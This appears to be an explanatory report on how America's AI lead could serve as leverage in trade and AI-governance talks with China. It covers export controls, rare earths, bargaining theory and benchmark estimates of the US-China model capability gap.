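# AI leadership as US leverage in trade and governance talks with China

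## What are the United States and China bargaining over?

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). They compete over it commercially and militarily, and in 2026 their governments began to negotiate over it, largely in the same meetings where they negotiate over tariffs, minerals and soybeans. The AI negotiations cover goods, above all the computer chips that AI systems run on. They also cover the dangers of AI, such as misuse by terrorists or a malfunction that one government mistakes for an attack by the other.

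US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). The remark does not appear in Bessent's prepared text, *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, which deals mostly with supply chains, trade and the dollar. If he is right, selling China better chips would weaken its reason to talk to the extent that the sales narrowed the gap. If China would talk even without the US lead, protecting that lead may still be wise for other reasons, but it is not needed to keep China in the talks.

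Bessent's remark is a claim about leverage, the ability to get a concession because refusing would hurt the other side more than agreeing. It implies that China makes a concession by talking, but Chinese officials do not describe the talks that way. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said in May that the two countries needed to work together as "two leading AI powers".

### What each side has that the other wants

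Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and computer code, and serving the model to millions of users takes many more. The processing capacity that does this work is called compute. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies pack by the tens of thousands into data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want, and the factories that make the best ones depend on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. A developer who cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them through cloud access, which means using somebody else's data centre over the internet. That data centre can be in a third country.

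Washington restricts much of this through export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and keeps a list of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American technology. Since 2022 the United States has put sweeping restrictions on shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Smugglers still bring in some advanced chips, though nobody knows how many. The controls also have exceptions. In late 2025 President Donald Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip below the company's best. Officials have also considered restricting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries.

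China wants more than technology. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, expected Beijing to seek lower tariffs, more access to the American market, looser sanctions and export controls, and perhaps a shift in the US position on Taiwan.

Above all, Washington wants China to supply rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Other countries have the ore, but China does most of the refining. Refined rare earths are therefore a chokepoint, a product that others need and that one country can cut off. Advanced chips are another, controlled by the United States. In its fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House reported that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium,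 neodymium and indium, and about Chinese restrictions on selling the equipment and technology for processing rare earths. The United States likewise limits sales of the equipment China could use to make its own advanced chips.

The rest of the American list is more ordinary. By the White House's account, China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028 (prorated for 2026), on top of earlier promises to buy soybeans. It also renewed the import listings of more than 400 American beef plants, which is a matter of market access, or permission to sell in China at all. In September the White House added coal to the list, at least 10 million metric tons in both 2027 and 2028, as Yonhap reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

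The two governments have already traded some of these things. In the autumn of 2025, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. Among other terms the White House listed in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend new controls on rare earths, and the United States would lower tariffs and suspend for a year a rule extending its export controls to affiliates of listed companies.

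AI models themselves are harder to stop at a border. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable at a given time) secret. They sell access over the internet and restrict that access in China. Many Chinese developers instead publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. No government can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. American companies increasingly use these models, partly because they can be cheaper, as Al Jazeera noted in *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

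Even a closed model's answers can be used to train another model. This is called distillation. The model being copied is usually the stronger one, and the method can save the developer a great deal of money. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American products this way. It had made a similar accusation in April, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless. If the accusations are true, the answers of the best American models are among the things that China wants and Washington would like to withhold.

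### A ladder of cooperation

AI governance cooperation covers any joint arrangement to manage the risks of AI. Roughly from least to most demanding, the possible arrangements are talking, warning each other of incidents, sharing test methods, barring particular uses, and limiting development. The least demanding take little more than officials' time. More demanding ones require a government to disclose information about its own systems, and the most demanding require it to give up some of its freedom to build them.

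American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva in May 2024 for what both sides described as an opening exchange of views (Keaten, 2024, *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*). Such a meeting binds neither country, but it can still be useful. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued that Trump and Xi only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, and did not need a formal agreement (ABC News, 2026, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*).

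Warning of incidents is a harder promise to make, because the government that gives the warning has to admit something. If an AI system interfered with one country's nuclear command network, that country's government might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack, and a call from the other capital could prevent a catastrophe. But the caller would be admitting to a rival that it had lost control of a system, and revealing something about what that system can do. The two governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear at the time which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Those details will determine how much each government gives up by promising to warn the other.

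Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But sharing a detailed test may reveal part of how to carry out an attack, because testers checking whether a model can break into a power grid, for example, have to specify which attacks would count as success. A government's choice of tests may also reveal what its own models can nearly do. General advice about testing is safer to share, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to roughly that. They favour a modest exchange of technical practice on matters such as cybersecurity and weapons-related misuse, and oppose anything resembling an arms-control treaty.

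Barring a particular use of AI takes an option away from someone, often the armed forces. For example, security experts from both countries have proposed that humans keep control over consequential cyberattacks. A military that expects autonomous attacks to be faster than supervised ones would give up an advantage under such a rule, and it could not easily tell whether its opponent had done the same. Limits on use are not always harder to agree on than channels for reporting AI incidents, though. In late 2024 the two governments affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, well before they had any such channel. A promise like that is easy to make if neither side wants to do what it forbids.

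A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could require a larger concession from China than it first appears. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that AI may give small groups or even individuals abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have, and that neither country gains from this. It is easy to agree that nobody should use AI in this way, but enforcing the ban might mean keeping some capable models from open release. That would fall hardest on Chinese developers, whose strategy is to spread affordable open models around the world.

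The top issue is whether to limit AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In the same essay he urged Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation, while Trump has argued that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States. Under an agreed limit, the United States could lose some or all of its lead, or, if the limit froze both countries where they stand, China could remain permanently behind. The two governments' AI dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

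Bessent's remark in June was about China's willingness to have a discussion, which is the least demanding form of cooperation. Even if he is right, the American lead could still be too weak an inducement to get China to agree to a limit on AI development, or even to give a frank warning.

### Who negotiates

The largest decisions rest with Trump and Xi, who met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They plan to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). AI is one of many subjects they discuss. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and that the two also discussed trade, drugs, online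 fraud and Taiwan.

Bessent, the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, hold the preparatory talks. By September 2026 they had been meeting for 16 months, at first over trade. When they met in New York that month, the Americans proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, and Bessent and Greer announced that a new Board of Trade, which will manage trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive, was ready to start work. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, reported both from the same day of talks. Bessent has described himself as one of the "point people" on American AI policy and as the point person on economic relations with China.

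Because the same people handle both subjects, they can easily arrange issue linkage, which means making a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another, such as a looser chip rule in return for a safety agreement. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, believes Washington should consider that trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks altogether.

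Bessent could not make such a trade unless the Commerce Department or the president agreed. When CNBC asked him in May about approvals for H200 chip sales, he said he had no knowledge of them and that Commerce makes those decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. Since September, official US texts have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both countries had agreed to the term. China's State Council nevertheless announced the same talks as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to a comparison of the two announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

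### Timeline

- October 2022: The United States imposes sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese envoys hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce at Busan.
- December 2025: Trump decides to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments agree to open a dialogue on AI.
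- 24 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington, where their governments establish the AI dialogue and agree to set up an incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 10 January 2027: The trade truce runs out unless the two governments extend it again.

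## When does a technological lead give bargaining power?

Bargaining theorists begin with what each side can expect if negotiations fail. The better a government would do without an agreement, the more easily it can turn down a poor one. So the American lead in AI gives Washington leverage only if it improves what the United States could expect without a deal or worsens what China could expect.

### Splitting the gains

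Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, put this idea in mathematical form. He asked which arrangement two people would settle on if they could cooperate in more than one way, assuming that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. His answer is the arrangement that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured from what that person would have without a deal. If they can pay each other in money, or in anything else that both value at the same rate, each gets their no-deal payoff plus half the surplus, which is the amount by which a deal is worth more than the two no-deal payoffs combined.

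Suppose that cooperation on AI would be worth a total of 100 to the United States and China. The numbers in this section are illustrative because nobody has measured these payoffs, and they show only the direction of each effect.

| Situation | US no-deal payoff | China's no-deal payoff | Surplus | Split (US/China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60/40 |
| After US export controls | 36 | 10 | 54 | 63/37 |
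| After Chinese retaliation | 21 | 7 | 72 | 57/43 |
| Both expect to do well alone | 60 | 45 | none | no deal |

At the start, the United States gets its no-deal payoff of 40 plus half of the surplus of 40, for a total of 60. Washington then imposes export controls. These cost American companies some sales, so the US no-deal payoff falls by 4, but China's falls by 10, and the American share of a deal rises to 63. China retaliates, for instance by withholding rare earths. This hurts China a little and the United States a lot, and the American share falls to 57. Both countries now need a deal more than they did before the controls, and the United States would get less from it.

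With a total of 100, the rule comes down to one line:

US share = 50 + (US no-deal payoff − China's no-deal payoff) / 2

The split depends only on the difference between what each side would get without a deal. A government can therefore improve its terms by taking a step that hurts itself, as long as it hurts the other side more once the other side has responded.

Nash's 1950 theory does not strictly cover export controls, because it assumes that neither side can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases where the two sides can threaten each other. Each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree, and the threats determine the no-deal payoffs. Real governments can back out of their threats, a problem that the arithmetic above does not account for.

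The even split is also a simplification. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a pen, a knife and other items. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are arbitrary, so nobody can say who gained more. Much of what the United States and China exchange is similarly hard to compare, because soybeans have a market price and a warning about an AI accident does not.

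In the last row of the table, the leader expects to win the race and values having no deal at 60, while China values it at 45. Together they want at least 105 from a deal worth only 100, so no split can satisfy both, however skilled or friendly the negotiators are. Sebenius and Singh raised this possibility about the long nuclear negotiations with Iran, writing that the talks might have failed because of hostility and clumsy diplomacy, or because no deal existed that both sides would accept. The governments did reach a deal in 2015, which suggests that what each side expects without a deal can change considerably in a few years.

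If both governments are confident of doing well in an AI race, at least one may be mistaken. Suppose American officials learned something that lowered the value they place on having no deal from 60 to 50. The two payoffs would then add up to 95, leaving a small surplus to share. A lead can therefore prevent cooperation by making the leader too confident, even though it would improve the leader's terms in any deal it signed.

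### A lead and a chokepoint

A technological lead mainly improves the leader's own no-deal outcome. If American companies have the best models, the United States can expect economic and military benefits whether or not China signs anything. A chokepoint makes the other side's no-deal outcome worse, as when Washington can stop China from buying advanced chips.

The economist Albert Hirschman drew a similar distinction in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His "influence effect" is the power a country gains over a trading partner that could not easily do without the trade or move it elsewhere. This power comes from being able to interrupt the trade, so it corresponds to a chokepoint. His "supply effect" is the strength a country gains by using trade to build up stocks and by dealing with reliable partners, which makes it less exposed to foreign pressure. The economist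 Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in the stockpiling of rare earths and in efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. He also names both America's large market and its high-tech leadership as sources of President Trump's leverage. However, Washington can close its market to Chinese goods, while its technological lead gives it something to withhold only if China depends on buying the technology.

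The distinction matters for Bessent's claim that the Chinese talk about AI because America is ahead. If the American lead grows from the starting point of 40 and 20, so that the United States would get 50 without a deal and China would still get 20, the split moves to 65/35 in America's favor. But China now gains only 15 by signing, down from 20, so it has less reason to want a deal.

A lead would make China keener to reach a deal only if it harmed China by more than it benefited the United States. This could happen if Chinese leaders feared that a more advanced American military AI would leave them unable to defend their interests, or that an American company would build something dangerous that it could not control. In the first case, the lead itself makes China's no-deal outcome worse, even without export controls. Whether Chinese leaders have these fears cannot be determined from the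 theory.

China may also want a deal because of dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. Suppose the risk of an AI-assisted terrorist attack lowers each country's no-deal payoff by 10, to 30 and 10. Each side then gains 30 from a deal instead of 20, but the split is still 60/40. Both governments have a stronger reason to cooperate, and neither has gained leverage over the other.

Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how governments use international networks, such as those for payments or data, to coerce each other. Companies tend to route their business through a few central hubs because it is efficient. A government with authority over a hub can use it as a chokepoint to cut off rivals. It can also watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. They call the whole practice weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*,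 defines it as a country exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

To cut other countries off from a network, a government needs both a hub and institutions that can order the hub to refuse service. Farrell and Newman compared two cases in which the United States had a strong position. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude adversaries, so long as the allies agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect a great deal of information from the American companies at the center, but it lacked the legal means to make them cut other countries off. The European Union had potential authority over SWIFT, the main messaging service for international banking, but its financial regulation was too fragmented for it to make much use of that authority.

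Advanced chips resemble the financial case because Washington has a licensing agency and influence over allied suppliers. Open-weight models look more like the oil market, Farrell and Newman's example of a trade with too many suppliers for anyone to control.

Chokepoints also weaken with use. When Washington cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, the decision appears to have led Beijing to seriously reconsider how much China should depend on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman expected this kind of reaction in general, reasoning that users stay in a network only while leaving is worse than staying, and that each use of the network as a weapon makes staying look worse. A government therefore gets the most from a chokepoint when the other side has not yet had time or reason to develop alternatives.

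### A threat needs a promise

Cutting a rival off does not by itself obtain anything from it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat contains an assurance that whoever makes it will hold back if the other side complies. Without that assurance, the other side has no reason to comply.

Suppose chip controls harm China by 10 units, and Washington offers to lift them in exchange for an AI safety measure that would harm China by 6. China should compare the probability that Washington lifts the controls if China agrees with the probability that Washington lifts them even if China refuses. The offer is worth taking only if the first probability minus the second, multiplied by 10, is more than 6.

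- If China expects an 80% chance of relief after agreeing and 10% after refusing, agreeing brings it 7, and it should accept.
- If the chances are 30% and 10%, agreeing brings it 2. China does not believe the promise.
- If they are 80% and 40%, agreeing brings it 4. China believes the promise but doubts the threat, since there is a fair chance that American chip companies will persuade Washington to sell anyway.

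Washington can lose its leverage if China doubts either its threat to keep chip controls or its promise to ease them, and making one more believable can weaken the other. When officials describe the controls as a permanent necessity of national security, the threat is believable, but it is hard to believe that they would trade them away. Treating the controls as negotiable makes the promise easier to believe, but it also encourages China to think that it might get the chips for a smaller concession, such as buying soybeans.

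Schelling also distinguished between threats meant to prevent an action and threats meant to compel one. The second kind is harder to use. A government can try to deter an attack by saying how it would respond and then waiting. But to get a rival to sign an agreement or admit inspectors, it has to say what it wants and by when, and the rival has to be seen giving in. Most of what the United States might want from China on AI, other than restraint in particular uses, would require this second kind of threat.

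Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a government also has to give something up when a promise succeeds. With a threat, the harm comes from failure, because the government then has to carry it out or lose face. If Washington offers better chips and China accepts, China gets the chips, and the American lead in compute may shrink. A country that trades away part of its lead for cooperation has to consider how much will be left for the next negotiation.

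### Bargaining over a deal and enforcing it

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between governments into two stages. Governments first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, and then each has to be kept from cheating on it. The paper argues that almost every negotiation involves both stages and that each affects the other, whereas other scholars had tended to treat them as different kinds of problem found in different subjects.

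He modeled the bargaining as a contest of patience between two countries that prefer different deals. Each holds out for its preferred deal, and both lose from the delay until one gives in. In this model, the more powerful country is the one that loses less by going without an agreement, which is the same idea as Nash's no-deal payoff in a different setting. In a version where neither country knows exactly how much the other loses from delay, the more powerful one holds out longer and gets the deal it wants.

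After that the two countries face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each would gain in the short run by breaking the deal while the other kept it, although both would lose if both broke it. What restrains them is the prospect of losing the other's cooperation later. Fearon found that a deal is easier to enforce when

- the two governments care more about the future;
- they can detect and answer violations quickly;
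- the short-run gain from cheating is small;
- going back to no cooperation would be costly.

If two countries are equally powerful, the one that gets less from a lopsided deal has more reason to break it. A weaker country will tolerate worse terms because it has more to lose if cooperation ends. So if the United States used its leverage to get very favorable terms, the agreement would last only while China remained weak enough to accept them.

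Caring about the future has a second effect, which was Fearon's main discovery. It makes deals easier to enforce, but it also makes governments bargain harder, because a favorable deal will pay off for longer. He worked out how long the two countries should expect to hold out in the equilibria where they do not settle at once:

expected delay = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each country loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which leaders discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one (x − y is 1, and each country loses 5 a year) and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year, and in the slowest equilibrium the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63%. If leaders discount the future by only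 2% a year, the expected delay rises to five years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 18%. A government that believes AI will shape the next century therefore has a strong reason to hold out for better terms.

The side that is ahead may decide to wait, expecting the other side to tire first. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reasoned this way about the arms race with the Soviet Union in a 1955 memo that Fearon quotes.

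In Fearon's model, if neither side expects an agreement to be enforceable, neither has a reason to bargain seriously. They may refuse to agree, or they may easily agree to something they don't intend to keep. It is therefore hard to infer anything from China's decision to talk. Governments give up little by holding talks when no enforceable agreement is in view, so it would take very little leverage, perhaps none, to bring such talks about. A hard fight over details would be better evidence that both governments expect the result to bind them. How governments might verify compliance with an AI agreement is as much a technical question as a political one, and the answer differs greatly between kinds of agreement.

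### A lead that both sides expect to shrink

In AI, the no-deal payoffs, treated so far as fixed, may change while the two sides negotiate. The political scientist Robert Powell examined shifting balances of power most fully in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The side that is gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand better terms later. If the shift is large and fast, the declining side may prefer a damaging confrontation now to a good deal that will not last.

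Powell's reasoning about war also applies to a race in technology. When both sides expect a lead to disappear, the follower has a reason to delay a deal. If the payoffs in the earlier example are yearly and both governments expect China to catch up in a year, the no-deal payoffs will then be 30 each and a deal will be split 50/50. A permanent agreement signed today would give China 40 every year, while waiting would give it only its no-deal payoff of 20 this year but 50 in each year after. By waiting, China would get 20 less in the first year and 10 more in each later year, so its total would be higher from the fourth year on.

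Washington could make signing now more attractive by letting China renegotiate once it had caught up. China would then get 40 this year and 50 afterward, so it would have no reason to wait. But the United States would keep its better terms for only one year. It cannot easily turn a temporary lead into permanent terms, because the longer the terms last, the more reason China has to wait for better ones.

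The leader has its own reason to refuse a deal. Suppose American officials believe that one more year of strict controls, with no deal, would make their lead permanent and secure a 60/40 split in their favor in every later year. They believe a deal now would let China catch up, making the split 50/50 in later years. China would get 20 this year without a deal, so the most it could offer the United States is the other 80, which is 40 more than the United States would get by refusing. But the United States would then get 10 less in every later year. If officials look more than four years beyond the first, no offer China can make today is large enough.

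That result depends heavily on the belief that a year of pressure would decide the race. If controls only slow China down, or push it to develop its own chips faster, the US gains much less by refusing a deal. Many disagreements about chip controls are about whether this belief is right. An official who thinks whoever is ahead in two years will stay ahead for good will want to keep every advantage, while one who expects the lead to shrink whatever Washington does should want to bargain with it soon.

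### When the other side's gain is a danger

A government may turn down a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains. They have argued for decades about how often it prevents cooperation, partly because it is easy to confuse with ordinary haggling. A country that demands a bigger share may be worried about its rival's future strength or may just want more for itself.

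Fearon set a strict test for telling them apart. Relative gains block a deal only if one side fears that the other will later use its gains to threaten or extort it, and the two cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance of power. He found little evidence of such a fear in the trade disputes among allies that other scholars had offered as examples. Powell had argued similarly in 1991 that relative gains get in the way of cooperation when they would let a country use force profitably, and matter much less when they would not.

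The United States and China come much closer than trading allies to meeting Fearon's first condition. Each sees the other as a possible military opponent, and the same chips can train a medical model or a military one. His second condition depends on what they are negotiating about. A phone call to warn of an AI accident hardly changes the balance of power, sharing a detailed test of a model's ability to attack computer networks could change it somewhat, and selling advanced chips could change it a lot. If relative gains are the main obstacle, the two governments should find it easiest to cooperate where cooperation makes neither stronger.

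This also limits what the leader can offer in a deal. Chips would help China advance in AI, which is why China values them and why Washington hesitates to sell them. Lower tariffs or permission to invest in the United States would do less for Chinese AI, so they would be safer to offer, but they would work only if China wanted them badly enough.

### Linking AI to other issues

Trading a concession on tariffs for a concession on AI is an example of issue linkage. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known linkage proposals seemed to be attempts by governments to use their bargaining power on an issue where they were strong to make gains on one where they were not. President Richard Nixon did this when he tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports. But linkage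 can also benefit both sides, and Tollison and Willett set out to analyze that possibility.

Linking two issues works when each country gains more from one of them than the other country loses. Suppose the United States would gain 10 from a system of AI incident warnings, while China would lose 4 because it would have to reveal more than it wants to. China would gain 12 from a looser American rule on chip sales, and the United States would lose 6. Neither proposal passes on its own, since each leaves one side worse off. Together they leave the United States 4 better off and China 8 better off.

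Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. Adding an issue can make a deal possible, let the stronger side extract more, or prevent a deal that would otherwise have gone through. As an example of the last effect, suppose an incident channel is worth 5 to each country, so both would sign. China then insists on tying it to a chip rule that would be worth 12 to China but leave the United States 15 worse off. The package would leave the United States 10 worse off, so both measures would fail unless China added something else that Washington values at more than 10. Separating the issues would help here because the two countries could still agree on the channel.

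Sebenius also warned of problems that this sort of calculation leaves out, such as added complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, and trouble within the negotiating organizations. A package that combines chips with AI safety can also make cooperation on AI depend on trade, so that a tariff dispute shuts down an emergency hotline. But a government has a stronger reason not to cheat if it would lose several benefits at once.

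Once Washington has given a concession for one thing, it cannot offer it for another. If it relaxes a chip rule to get rare earths, it cannot offer the same relaxation for AI incident warnings, though it could threaten to reverse it. The United States may therefore have strong leverage over China but none left for AI governance. That depends on what the president wants most, which may well be minerals or aircraft orders.

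### Conditions for turning a lead into leverage

A lead alone can help a government hold out for better terms, but it is not enough to win a concession on AI governance that the other side would otherwise refuse. Small concessions, such as attending a meeting, depend little on conditions 6 to 8, while limits on AI development would depend heavily on all eight.

1. **Dependence.** The lead makes refusal costly for the other side. Usually this means that the leader controls something the other side needs and cannot soon replace, and has the laws, agencies and allies to withhold it.
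2. **Net advantage.** Withholding it hurts the other side more than it hurts the leader, even after the other side has retaliated.
3. **Room for a deal.** Both governments expect to do better with the agreement than without it. The leader is not so sure of winning the race that no possible offer would satisfy it.
4. **A believable threat and promise.** The other side expects the leader to keep up the pressure if it refuses and to ease it if it agrees.
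5. **A deliberate link.** The leader asks for cooperation on AI in return, and does not spend the same concession on something it wants more.
6. **Time.** The advantage lasts long enough that the other side cannot gain by waiting for it to disappear.
7. **Enforcement.** Each government can find out soon enough whether the other is keeping the agreement, and can respond if it is not.
8. **A safe price.** What the leader gives in return does not strengthen its rival so much that the leader would regret the bargain.

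## How far ahead is the United States, and in what?

The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. American models on public sale are months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead is about seven to one in compute and about twenty-five to one in the output of the two countries' main AI chip designers. It is unclear whether the United States leads in adoption, since American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models. In negotiations, the size of each lead matters less than whether Washington can keep China from benefiting from it.

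### Counting a gap in months

The claim that China is three months behind in models means that an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score on some set of tests three months earlier. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the results are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's reckoning the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If progress were steady, points would convert directly into time:

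gap in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) / 14

A Chinese model with a score of 170.5 would be 3.5 points behind Fable 5.2, or three months.

Because progress is uneven, a small difference in score can change the measured gap by months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, between OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, Kimi was five months behind. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points lower, the count would have started from GPT-5's release in August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and at the top of that range Kimi would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

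Measuring the gap by when an American model first reached the same score also tends to understate it, because companies improve their models in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded Kimi's score of 151.6. If American scores had risen steadily between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they would have passed 151.6 in late September, and Kimi would have been nearly seven months behind instead of five. This may be why Epoch's averages for early 2026 look inconsistent. They put the best open-weight models four months, or 8 points, behind, although a gain of 8 points usually takes almost seven months.

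### Three months or eight?

The smallest recent estimate comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. He used the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 reached at the start of September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so a comparison of countries would put the gap at launch at only 52 days. Willison also noted that on another of Artificial Analysis's scales, Kimi started out ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only one American model.

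The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arrived at a much larger figure in May 2026. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, to be about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and only the difference between them matters:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

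CAISI estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight given to five fields. DeepSeek's model nearly kept up in some fields, solving 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges.

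On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model was only about two months behind. Part of the difference is probably that CAISI also used tests whose questions are not public. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, also finds a larger gap on private tests. It puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

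The eight-month figure is also becoming outdated. By July, CAISI (2026) had tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

Both governments worry about cybersecurity, and estimates of the gap there have changed over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks, one of which took 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not soon repeat the large jumps that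 two American models had made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The British and American institutes had jointly examined Kimi K3 in July. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

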